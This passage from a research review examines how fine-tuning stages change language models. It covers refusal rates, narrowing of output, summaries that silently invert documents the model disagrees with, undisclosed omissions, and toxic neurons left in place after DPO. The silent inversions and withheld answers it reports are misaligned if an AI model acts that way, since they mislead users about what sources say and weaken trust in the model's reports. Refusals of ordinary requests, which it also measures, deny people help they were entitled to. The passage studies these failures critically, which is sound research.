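| DPO | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| RLVR | 35.7% | 0.667 |

In Zahraei and colleagues' results, the refusal rate fell by more than half at SFT, returned to roughly the base model's level after DPO, and nearly doubled after RLVR. The paper incorrectly describes refusals as rising at every stage after the base model. Its statement that refusals "nearly quadruple" is true only from SFT onward. The increase from the base model to the final one is about 74%.

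The fall in refusals at SFT may have little to do with willingness to answer. The researchers counted any reply without a usable answer as a refusal, and a base model that hasn't learned to answer questions may go off topic. SFT teaches the model to answer in the requested form. If this explains the fall, the base model's 20.5% partly reflects failed attempts to answer, and the true rise in refusals since pretraining is larger than 74%. The data can't confirm this, because the refusal category includes both failed attempts and real refusals.

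Human annotators read 500 replies that the automatic judge had labelled as refusals and found that 27% contained a substantive answer, often after a disclaimer. Some models also answered as an AI assistant instead of playing the citizen. Maczan found that fine-tuning makes disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" more common, so part of the later rise could come from models dropping the role more often. However, the labelling errors were concentrated in two verbose models. Correcting for errors across all 26 models only reduced the average gap between refusal rates on sensitive and benign questions from 7.3 to 6.2 percentage points.

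That excess, which Zahraei and colleagues call the "safety tax", grew from SFT to DPO and again at RLVR in both the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 families. At the last checkpoint it was 25.3 points for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and 9.8 for the 7-billion-parameter one, so the difference between two models in the same family can be larger than the effect of a training stage.

Accuracy did not fall as refusals rose, which the researchers take as a sign that training hides answers without damaging them. But a model that learns to refuse the questions it would have got wrong can stay accurate on the rest even if its knowledge deteriorates. For the smaller OLMo model, the researchers therefore looked only at cases that all four checkpoints had answered. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO. This is good evidence against damage on those questions, but it doesn't cover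 the ones the later checkpoints refused.

For the refused questions, they read the model's probabilities at the first token of the reply. They kept only the tokens for the answer options, rescaled these to sum to one and took the average:

implied answer = Σ_y y p(y) / Σ_y p(y)

This is the same as setting aside the refusal column in the invented example and looking at the rest. Across the models, the implied answers to refused questions had an accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for answers the models gave freely. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto", in which the model has a reasonably accurate answer available but refuses instead.

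The difference of 0.028 is small and compares one set of questions with another. It disappeared on average when the researchers widened the sensitive group from 29 questions to 222. Reversing or relabelling the options could also change the implied answer to any single question. The result therefore supports the modest claim that refused answers were about as accurate as the rest, but the evidence that models withhold their *better* answers comes from a narrow set of topics.

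The researchers also varied the strength of an internal direction associated with refusal, which moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%. When they removed the direction, the model gave the answer that its option probabilities had implied. To find the stage at which the veto appears, they used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. In Tulu-3-8B, one feature was active on 28.6% of sensitive questions and on no benign ones. It was already present after DPO, and they conclude that DPO probably installed it.

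That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Finding the feature after DPO shows only that it appeared no later than DPO. Disabling it shifted the model's predicted answers to sensitive questions on average over 30 repetitions, but the shift was in the expected direction in only 16 of them. The same method found nothing comparable in OLMo or Llama. The rise in refusals between the SFT and DPO checkpoints is better evidence that DPO matters, but it doesn't show whether the effect comes from the method or its data.

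A test of Apertus with a simpler request provides a partial check. Otroshi Shahreza gave the model confidential records of invented people, told it not to share them with anyone else, and had a user ask directly for another person's details. In the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO cut the disclosure rate from 32% to 4%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate stayed about the same across stages. The difference may not be due to size, because Xu, Turki and colleagues used somewhat different preference data for the two models. The smaller model trained on pairs collected during training, and the larger on a mixture of these and pairs prepared beforehand.

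### How far each stage narrows the output

Refusal rates leave out most of what fine-tuning does to ordinary text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many continuations a model is seriously considering at each step. Their "branching factor" is

B = exp( H / N )

where H is the entropy of the model's whole output, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and N is the output's length in tokens. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4, and one that was always certain would have a factor of 1.

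Overall, fine-tuned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of a reply, the drop could be as large as tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Fine-tuning affected the branching factor more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

To find out which stage was responsible, they generated stories with checkpoints of OLMo 2, an earlier series. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered it more, by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In checkpoints from another open project, SFT lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then lowered it to 2.17. SFT had the larger effect in two of the three cases, which is too few to support a general rule.

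Squeezing comes from penalising rejected answers, so it would predict DPO's further narrowing, but it cannot explain why SFT, which has no rejected answers, also narrowed the output. The researchers also found that DPO kept more variety when it repeatedly collected new pairs from the current model than when it trained on a fixed set. They suggest that the newer pairs expose the model to parts of its range that a fixed set misses. Squeezing would also predict this result, because it should be weaker on a model's own recent answers, as it should be in GRPO.

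Yang and colleagues think fine-tuning mostly steers a model onto narrow paths it already learned in pretraining. They had the base model Llama-3-70B write replies and let a small chat model supply a word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these insertions came early, and the branching factor dropped after them. Giving a base model the opening of a refusal has a similar effect, though the openings here were words like "Sure".

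Base models also became more predictable as their output went on, even when the prompt was a string of random characters, so some narrowing happens without fine-tuning. Replacing the text so far with random tokens made the branching factor jump and then begin to fall again in both base and fine-tuned models. A fair comparison between training stages must therefore use the same positions in the output.

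The branching factor measures how widely probability is spread, so it can't show which words gain. If training swapped the probabilities of a slur and its polite synonym, the branching factor at that position would stay the same. In the invented example, suppose the 0.35 for "all other words" is divided evenly among 1,000 words. The branching factor is then about 34 before training. It falls to about 3 in the refusal column but rises to about 39 in the redirection column, because the probability is more evenly divided among the disfavoured word and its synonyms. A fall in the branching factor is therefore compatible with refusal training, while a stage that only replaced words with their synonyms might leave it unchanged.

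### Words that mark a style

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compared how often 24 features of wording, punctuation and formatting appeared in the output of 17 models and in text written by people. The features included "delve into", "in conclusion", semicolons and bulleted lists. Safety training would not be expected to penalise any of the words counted, but they can show whether fine-tuning changes vocabulary in general.

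Mahapatra compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. Each figure is the average of the ratios for all the features, so 1 would mean the same average frequency as in human text.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

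The ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, but Mahapatra concludes that instruction tuning doesn't make the style more extreme, because none of the differences is statistically significant. A high p-value on 24 very uneven features doesn't show that there is no effect.

A single formatting habit can dominate these averages and hide what happens to the words. OLMo's instruction-tuned version used headers about 2,100 times as often as the human text did. Headers alone contribute about 87 of its 104.60 average over 24 features, and without them the average would be about 18.

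The phrase "delve into", which many readers associate with chatbots, favors an earlier origin, because a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, overused it most, at about 178 times its rate in the human text. The comparison text may account for some of that excess, since Mahapatra used the Pile, an older public collection, for models whose training data are secret. Llama's more recent data could contain a good deal of chatbot-written text, in which case the phrase would have entered the base model through pretraining, even if fine-tuning an earlier model first made it common.

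The study compares base models with finished ones and has no checkpoints in between, so it can't show how much of the change comes from SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning.

### Following a word and its synonyms together

None of these studies follows a disfavoured word and its synonyms together through every stage. Ren and Sutherland came closest, but they tracked rewordings of ordinary answers, and Lee and colleagues' swear-word lists cover only one round of DPO. The large study of word probabilities during pretraining does not cover fine-tuning.

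The missing measurement would not be hard to make with existing checkpoints. Two ratios would be enough to tell the outcomes in the invented example apart.

| | Before | Proportional renormalisation | Redirection | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disfavoured word ÷ first synonym | 5.0 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| First synonym ÷ all other words | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.14 | 0.29 |

If training only adds a refusal in front of the old distribution, neither ratio changes. Lowering only the disfavoured word's probability changes the first ratio, and redirection changes both. A researcher could compute both ratios at each checkpoint to see which stage of training changes them. If a pretraining filter had already suppressed the word, the first ratio would be low in the base model and might hardly change afterwards.

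The contexts would need to include sentences in which the model is already partway through an answer, and the researcher would need neutral words as a control here too. (Dating changes in whole answers, such as the stage at which summaries become unfaithful, needs different tests.)

Apertus would be a good place to start, because its developers released the SFT examples, the preference pairs and the checkpoints. A researcher could count how often each charged word appears in the preferred and the rejected answers, then check whether the words that DPO lowered most appeared mainly in rejected answers. To test for cause, the researcher could repeat the DPO stage without the pairs containing those words and see whether the words still fell.

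## What replaces disfavoured content in whole answers

Changing a word doesn't always change the message. "Holy cow" serves the same purpose as the phrase it replaces, but replacing "strong evidence" with "no evidence" in a summary reverses the source's meaning. Researchers can't tell from token probabilities alone which happens in practice, so they have to sort whole answers by the message they convey.

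### Summaries of documents that contradict the model

Summaries make a good test because they can be checked against their source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces FaithConflict, a dataset built for this purpose. It contains 940 pairs of documents, averaging 264 words, each of which presents one claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair differ only in that claim. The "confirming" version makes a claim that fits what models have learned, such as that infants should sleep on their backs, and the "opposing" version contradicts it. Any consistent difference between the summaries therefore comes from the claim.

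Safety topics, including medical misinformation and stereotypes about social groups, account for 386 of the pairs. Another 248 concern mathematics and harmless facts, and the remaining 306 concern contested questions, on which a model should have no firm belief.

The researchers asked 22 checkpoints to summarise each document in one sentence, and another language model sorted the summaries into eight types. The examples below are invented and all summarise a document in which a study "confirmed" that infants should sleep on their stomachs, which is dangerous advice.

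| Type | Example | Counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | "A study confirmed that infants should sleep on their stomachs." | Yes |
| Open disclaimer | The same sentence, then "[Note: this contradicts medical advice.]" | Yes |
| Hedging | "A study claims that infants should sleep on their stomachs." | No |
| Editorial label | "A study falsely concluded that infants should sleep on their stomachs." | No |
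| Appended correction | The faithful sentence, then "However, they should sleep on their backs." | No |
| Reframing | "This is a hypothetical document about infant sleep." | No |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." | No |
| Silent inversion | "A study confirmed that infants should sleep on their backs." | No |

The main measure is the FaithGap:

FaithGap = faithful share on confirming documents − faithful share on opposing documents

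A gap of zero means the model is equally faithful whether or not it agrees with the source. All 22 checkpoints had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. They summarised at least 94.5% of the confirming documents faithfully, so they could do the task. On contested questions the gap was within five points of zero. Larger models usually had larger gaps, and Llama-3.1's rose from 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters to 26.1 at 70 billion.

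### From faithful summaries to silent inversions

For four models, Zahraei and colleagues could compare checkpoints after each stage of fine-tuning. The table gives the FaithGap over all topics, in percentage points.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

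The gap at least doubled after DPO in every model, and RLVR changed it little. On safety topics, Tulu-3 70B summarised 90.9% of the opposing documents faithfully after SFT but only 36.3% after DPO. Silent inversions, in which the model reported the opposite of the document, rose from 6.2% to 46.9% and became more common than faithful summaries. Hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

The figures for this model don't support the researchers' conclusion that DPO trains away the hedges and disclaimers that would have revealed the change. The model produced almost no hedges and no disclaimers after SFT, and hedges, editorial labels and appended corrections together rose from 2.8% to 16.9% after DPO. DPO made unfaithful summaries far more common without much changing how they were unfaithful. Silent inversions made up 68% of the unfaithful summaries after SFT and 74% after DPO. In Tulu-3 8B, that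 share fell from roughly 81% to 71%, although inversions rose from 10.1% to 37.8% of all summaries.

How often the model inverted a document also depended heavily on the prompt. The figures so far come from runs in which the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message, read only "You are a helpful assistant." The researchers also ran the test without a system prompt, and with a request to reason step by step before summarising. The table shows Tulu-3 70B's results on safety topics under all four conditions.

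| Prompt | Faithful, SFT | Faithful, DPO | Silent inversion, SFT | Silent inversion, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, summary only | 90.9% | 36.3% | 6.2% | 46.9% |
| No system prompt, summary only | 90.4% | 44.0% | 3.9% | 27.2% |
| System prompt, reasoning first | 83.4% | 56.0% | 2.6% | 22.3% |
| No system prompt, reasoning first | 73.3% | 68.7% | 4.7% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 46.9% is the highest of the four. In the last row, silent inversions were rarer after DPO than before it, though under the same conditions they rose slightly in the 8B model, from 10.4% to 13.7%. Zahraei and colleagues argue that the behavior is in the weights and that framing can't switch it off, because removing the system prompt barely changed most models' FaithGap. But the FaithGap doesn't distinguish between kinds of unfaithful summary. Removing one bland sentence cut this model's silent inversions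 by 20 percentage points, and a rise in editorial labels, from 7.3% to 17.4%, made up much of the difference. Training may make a model likely to depart from the source, but the prompt strongly affects whether the reader can tell.

None of these figures includes a base model, so they don't show whether the gap began in pretraining. A separate test does go back that far. The researchers sampled 128 summaries of each document from the final OLMo-3 7B model, then had the base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints score the same summaries:

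score = [log P(summary | document) − log P(summary)] / length in tokens

On safety topics, the base model scored faithful summaries above unfaithful ones more often than the final model did. This preference fell most sharply during DPO, but at every stage the faithful summary still scored higher more than half the time.

The formula subtracts how likely the summary would be without the document. That makes sense for measuring attention to the source, but it removes the quantity that matters most to the prior-likelihood account. A silently inverted summary usually matches what the model learned in pretraining, so it may have been likely even without the document. Likelihood displacement can also move probability to an opposite answer, but these experiments don't test whether that happens here.

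### The same gap, different replacements

Two models with nearly the same FaithGap can give readers very different responses. Over all topics, Tulu-3 70B had a gap of 31.2 points after DPO, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap of all, at 32.3. On safety topics, Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the opposing documents and silently inverted only 1.3%. Its refusals were selective. It faithfully summarised 87.5% of the documents containing medical or scientific misinformation, but only 25.2% of those making claims about social groups.

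Google's Gemma-3 27B added an open disclaimer to 24.4% of its summaries on safety topics. Summaries with such a disclaimer count as faithful. GPT-4o's results were more mixed, with 14.5% silent inversions and 11.7% hedges.

The FaithGap can also stay nearly the same when a model's behavior changes a great deal. When Claude reasoned first, its faithfulness to opposing documents fell from 66.7% to 10.3%. But it also treated the confirming documents as suspect, and its faithfulness to those fell from 99.0% to 42.4%. The FaithGap, which is the difference between the two rates, therefore only moved from 32.3 to 32.1.

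A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal an inversion either. In one case, GPT-4o summarized a document that claimed same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children. In its reasoning, the model described the study's design but misreported the result as "no evidence" of harm, so someone who read only the reasoning and the summary would not have noticed the error.

An instruction to report only what the document states helped ten of the fifteen models that received it, and raised GPT-4o's faithfulness on opposing documents from 78.6% to 96.1%. GPT-4o still reversed the meaning of some of these documents, including one that called people with mental illness inherently dangerous. Gemma-3 12B's faithfulness fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. The instruction also forbade adding any opinion, and Gemma stopped using the open disclaimers that had let it report a claim while disagreeing with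 it.

### Why DPO might produce inversions

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data penalise faithful summaries of harmful claims. If raters reject a summary because it repeats a harmful claim, the model may learn that repeating such a claim is worse than misreporting the source.

They tested this with the Tulu 3 reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers raters would prefer. They wrote a faithful and an unfaithful response for each document from fixed templates, so that writing quality wouldn't affect the scores. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% of pairs on safety topics. The researchers describe the signal as weakest where models are least faithful.

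That is true of the broad groups but not of the topics within them. The reward model preferred the faithful response 86% of the time on average across the two sets of claims about social groups, but only 59% of the time for medical and scientific misinformation. If this signal explained the behavior, models should have been more faithful on social groups, but Tulu-3 70B was less faithful there after DPO (32.6% against 46.2%). The reward model preferred unfaithful responses most strongly on harmless facts, such as whether the Sun orbits the Earth. When the researchers used real model outputs instead of templates, the preference for faithful responses on safety topics disappeared, perhaps because the real corrections were better written.

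This is also an indirect test, since DPO doesn't use a reward model. Counting how often raters rejected a faithful summary of a false claim in the DPO data would be more direct.

A training experiment provides better evidence. The researchers ran the Tulu 3 recipe twice on the base model Llama-3.1-8B, once with all the data and once without the examples that another model had identified as safety-related. In the second run, they repeated other examples in place of the missing ones to keep the amount of training the same. The gaps below are in percentage points.

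| Training | Score on safety tests | Gap, safety topics | Gap, facts and mathematics | Gap, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 88.2 | 17.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| SFT, no safety data | 49.6 | 14.9 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| DPO, all data | 80.1 | 40.4 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| DPO, no safety data | 48.4 | 32.9 | 25.0 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data reduced the final gap on safety topics from 40.4 to 32.9 points, so about four-fifths of it remained. The DPO stage added 18.0 points to that gap without safety data and 23.3 with it. By these figures, safety data worsens unfaithfulness on these topics, but most of the unfaithfulness comes from something else in the training, although the researchers call safety data a primary driver.

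A general preference for true statements is a plausible explanation. The filter was designed to keep examples that merely correct facts, so the remaining data could still have taught the model to correct what it reads. This explanation would also fit the gap on facts and mathematics, which grew during DPO with or without safety data. These results are therefore better evidence about preference tuning in general than about safety fine-tuning. They also come from one training run per condition, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

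In another experiment, the researchers repeated only the DPO stage for Tulu-3 8B, using 1,119 pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document. The new model's FaithGap was 10.7 points, about half the standard DPO model's 21.6. But the SFT checkpoint they started from had a gap of only 6.3 points under the same prompt. It was also faithful to 88.4% of opposing documents, compared with 86.7% for the new model. Most of the improvement over the standard DPO model may therefore have come from leaving out the usual preference data. The researchers didn't measure whether the new model was still safe.

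### Is a correction always a fault?

These results depend on the judge, Qwen-2.5 32B. Five people labelled 100 outputs without seeing the judge's answers, and their majority vote matched its labels on all 100 when the only choices were faithful and unfaithful. Its error rate could still be around 3%, which hardly matters for a gap of 30 points but could matter for the smallest gap, 3.8 points. The 100 outputs also came from a single model, so the judge might do worse on another model's style.

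The categories are more open to argument. An open disclaimer and an appended correction both report the claim and then dispute it, but only the disclaimer counts as faithful. A careful journalist might well write that a study "claims" something, but that wording counts as hedging. Claude sometimes described the documents as fabricated, which counts as unfaithful even though the researchers had made them up.

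Zahraei and colleagues limit their criticism to requests for what a source says. They accept that a model should step in when someone asks what to do, and they don't argue that models should spread misinformation. Many developers would be happy for a model to refuse to summarise a racist document, and a refusal at least misleads nobody about what the document says.

Silent inversion is much harder to defend. The infant-sleep summary gives readers correct information about infants but misleads them about what the document says. That might do no harm to someone who only wanted advice, but a doctor checking a leaflet before giving it to parents would wrongly conclude that it was safe to hand out.

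It is uncertain how often this happens outside the laboratory. The researchers also gave seven models 328 real social-media posts containing health misinformation. When the prompt simply asked for a summary, 37% to 46% of each model's answers were unfaithful, mostly because of hedging. Only two of the 4,592 answers, with and without reasoning, were silent inversions. Tulu-3 70B was not tested on the posts. Llama-3.1 70B inverted only 0.3% of them, compared with 24.6% of the FaithConflict documents on safety topics under the same kind of prompt.

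The posts were short and informal, while the FaithConflict documents were written to look as authoritative as possible. The researchers think that forceful claims provoke inversion and casual ones provoke softening. "The poster claims" may also just be the natural way to summarise a post. Either way, the high rates of silent inversion apply to a particular kind of document and shouldn't be read as estimates for everyday use.

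### Redirection by design

Developers can also choose the replacement. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as its safety rules allow. Earlier refusal training taught a model to classify the request and then either answer it fully or decline, whereas the new method evaluates the model's answer.

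The difference matters most for "dual-use" requests, which could have a harmless or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's public announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of someone asking how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. In the paper, the older model o3 answered one such question in full technical detail but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give the figures for the first version, but pointed to safety standards and offered to help write a list of questions for a supplier.

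Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply with

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both factors run from 0 to 1. A reply can count as helpful either because it does what the user asked or because it offers useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal. Some invented scores for a request that the model shouldn't answer in full show the effect.

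| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General explanation with safer options | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

A bare refusal gets a higher reward than a dangerous answer but a much lower one than a good substitute, meaning related content that the rules allow. Xu, Zhao and colleagues' unlearning method similarly favored vague but relevant answers.

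Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They tested a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. The model trained with the new method was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by an average of more than one point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though those two models differ in many other ways.

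The gain in helpfulness comes partly from how the scale is defined. A flat refusal scores 1, safety education 2 and concrete alternatives 3, so a model trained to offer alternatives was bound to score higher. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's rules, provide a more independent check. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful 30% of the time.

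GPT-5's unsafe replies were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This fits the idea that GPT-5 tends to give vaguer answers when it makes a mistake, rather than either helping fully or not at all.

These tests don't measure whether users can tell what the model has left out. The reward for helpfulness explicitly covers transparent refusals, but a general answer can also earn a high score without mentioning that a more detailed one exists, and the formula has no separate penalty for this omission. GPT-5 disclosed what it was withholding in its reply about fireworks, but the reply might have scored just as well without that disclosure.

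### Open deflection and undisclosed replacement

Most refusals of harmful requests are easy to recognise. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and classified each reply by what it did, regardless of how the model described it. The models failed to do what the user asked in 77% of cases. Of those replies, 90% declined explicitly, and the other 10% were implicit refusals, which the user had to infer.

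In 55% of the replies the model also offered to help with something else, and in 39% it provided a substitute, such as safety information. A reply could do both. Li and colleagues see providing a substitute as an example of OpenAI's approach, though the models came from several developers. The 39% is approximate because the judging model's labels for this feature agreed only moderately with human labels.

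The implicit 10% is this study's closest measure of undisclosed replacement. It includes replies that silently reinterpret a harmful request as a harmless one and answer that. But it also includes replies in which the model expresses discomfort without directly saying no, which most users would understand as a refusal. The share of undisclosed replacements among these replies is therefore probably below 10%. The study didn't analyse the 4% of all replies that complied in part, where a model could easily leave something out without saying so.

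Simpler classifications can miss replacement. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) sort replies to political prompts into complete refusals, partial refusals, direct answers and irrelevant output. They recognise that a model can also censor through omission or selective framing, but exclude this because it doesn't correspond to a refusal. Under their scheme, a summary that silently reversed its source's meaning would probably count as a direct answer.

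García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, found that the Chinese model Qwen3-Next-80B sometimes met sensitive political questions with a government-aligned account, a change of subject or an answer that left out key facts. They had a language model judge the replies and counted such evasions as refusals. A study that searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" could count the same replies as answers because they contain no such phrase, which makes refusal rates hard to compare between studies that use different methods.

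Whether a reader can notice a replacement is a separate matter from whether a refusal count includes it.

| Replacement | Can a reader notice it from the reply alone? | Would a search for refusal phrases find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, with or without an alternative | Yes | Usually |
| Disclaimer or appended correction | Yes | No |
| Editorial label | Yes, but the judgement may seem to be the source's own | No |
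| Hedging | Only in part, because the source's stronger wording is missing | No |
| General answer to a specific question | Often, if the reader wanted the details | Only if the model openly declines to give them |
| Change of subject | Usually | No |
| Omission | Rarely | No |
| Silent inversion | No | No |

Refusal counts can be a misleading measure of how much a model changes what its sources say. On the FaithConflict documents about safety topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost half the time, while Tulu-3 70B never refused after DPO. Counting only refusals would make Tulu look more faithful, even though it reported the opposite of what nearly half the documents said.

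## Whether the displaced content remains inside the model

When Tulu-3 70B's summary stated the opposite of a document's claim, the model may still have represented the real claim internally, but the summary alone can't show whether it did. A refusal also can't show whether the model has an answer, although Zahraei and colleagues' "alignment veto" results suggest that the model often has one.

People who say that unwanted content is "still in there" after safety fine-tuning can mean three things. Suppose training stops a model from insulting some group. The model still represents the stereotype behind the insults if researchers can find it in the weights or internal activity. The stereotype still influences outputs if it affects, for example, which jobs the model suggests for people. Training has pushed the stereotype into another form only if the training that removed the insults also made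 the biased suggestions more common.

There is good evidence that models still represent toxic language after DPO, and that dialect prejudice still influences what they write after training on human feedback. Researchers have not shown that safety training pushed either one into another form.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model computes its logits from a hidden embedding, a list of numbers that it builds up in layers. Each layer adds to each token's list before passing it on. Researchers have two fairly simple ways to find out what these lists contain.

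A linear probe is a small classifier that multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, such as how toxic the text is. The weights form a list of the same length, which researchers treat as a direction in the model's internal space. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer of GPT-2 medium, using 561,808 comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic. It correctly classified 94% of the comments they had held back from training.

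A probe can be accurate without detecting toxicity. If nine in ten comments were harmless, a probe that called every comment harmless would be right 90% of the time. Even a good probe shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it. But Lee and colleagues also subtracted the probe's direction from GPT-2's internal activity as it wrote, and average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.245, so the direction does affect the output.

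The other method, called the logit lens, converts the list of numbers from a middle layer into word probabilities as if it had come from the last layer. The results are approximate because training fits the conversion step only to the last layer.

Lee and colleagues used the logit lens on 295 prompts that had originally made GPT-2 say "sh-t". Before DPO, a few layers produced most of the rise in the word's probability. That rise was much smaller after DPO. This counts against the idea that the model forms the word as before and blocks it only at the end, because the probability would then still have risen as usual through the middle layers before dropping.

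### Toxic vectors that DPO left in place

The layers that raised the swear word most were all multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. GPT-2 medium has 24 of these, each with 4,096 neurons. Every neuron has a key vector k, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector v, which it adds to the list when it responds. For an incoming list x, the layer adds

MLP(x) = Σ_i m_i v_i, where m_i = f(k_i · x)

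The function f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative numbers into small negative ones. The result, m_i, is the neuron's activation.

Lee and colleagues selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. One of them promotes several swear words along with "crap", "garbage" and "trash". Removing this vector put "cow" ahead of "crap", as DPO did, probably because the vector promotes the vulgar word and its milder synonyms together.

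DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors. The researchers compared the weights before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was above 0.99 for every parameter, including the toxic vectors.

The toxic neurons' activation fell after training. For example, suppose k · x is 2 before training and −0.1 afterwards because x has shifted slightly. The neuron's activation drops from about 1.95 to −0.05, so it practically stops promoting swear words even though its own weights haven't changed.

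The shift in x came from many tiny changes in earlier layers. Most neurons are nearly inactive on any given text, with small negative activations. DPO nudged many of their value vectors in the direction opposite to the shift. Multiplying by a negative activation reverses each nudge, so together they moved x away from the region where the toxic neurons respond. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small and widely spread because DPO discourages the model from drifting from its frozen copy.

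The unchanged toxic vectors are strong evidence that GPT-2 kept the means of producing toxic text. The general similarity of the weights is much weaker evidence. Changes this small cut toxicity by more than half, so equally small changes could have altered other things the model had learned. The vectors were also less active on the tested prompts, so the toxic content is "still represented" in the model's weights more than in what it computes while answering.

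### How much the toxic neurons explain

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether toxic neurons becoming less active was enough to explain DPO's effect. In each of four models that had not been through DPO, they set the activations of the 256 neurons closest to a toxicity probe to those neurons' average values after DPO, and left everything else unchanged. If these neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as much as it did under DPO.

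| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | With only the 256 neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

The toxic neurons accounted for at most a quarter of the effect, and very little of it in two of the newer models. The rest came from small shifts in activation across all the MLP neurons. Some neurons promoted toxic words less strongly, while others, whose value vectors point away from toxicity, suppressed those words more strongly. The GPT-2 scores differ from the earlier ones because the two studies used different automatic scorers.

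Yang and colleagues then changed all the neurons whose contribution had moved away from toxicity. This lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and nearly as much in the other two models. They left out the neurons that had moved toward toxicity, which made up 42% to 48% of the total. They see these neurons as part of a balance between opposing effects, but we would also expect such an even split if most of the shifts had nothing to do with toxicity.

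The split also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons counted as toxic on one and anti-toxic on another.

These results change the explanation of how DPO works more than the conclusion about what remains in the model. DPO barely changed the value vectors in any of the four models, so the survival of the toxic ones is not limited to GPT-2.

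### A separate signal for unsafe requests

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied something closer to refusal training than DPO on swear words, which involves no refusals. The experiments mostly used small models and an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with some text to perform it on, and the combination determined whether the input was unsafe. In English, for example, "design" is harmless with "cycle" but not with "bomb". The models learned to follow safe instructions and to answer every unsafe one with a single "null" token.

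The researchers compared supervised training, DPO and a form of unlearning that also taught the null answer. Let W be a layer's weights before safety training, ΔW the change that training made, and a the layer's input. The layer then computes

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa

For safe inputs, the added term ΔWa was close to zero. For unsafe inputs, it was larger and pointed mostly in directions that the old weights could hardly produce. The layer still performed its old calculation, and training had added a signal that marked the input as unsafe. This is close to what the gating account predicts.

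Safety training changed the model's internal activity for unsafe inputs. Afterward, a single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variation among them, compared with 12% among safe inputs. The model's top output also became less sensitive to small changes in an unsafe input. Both results are consistent with a model that gives every unsafe request the same answer. They also suggest that the details of a request made up a smaller part of the internal activity, so the model may not have preserved the content exactly.

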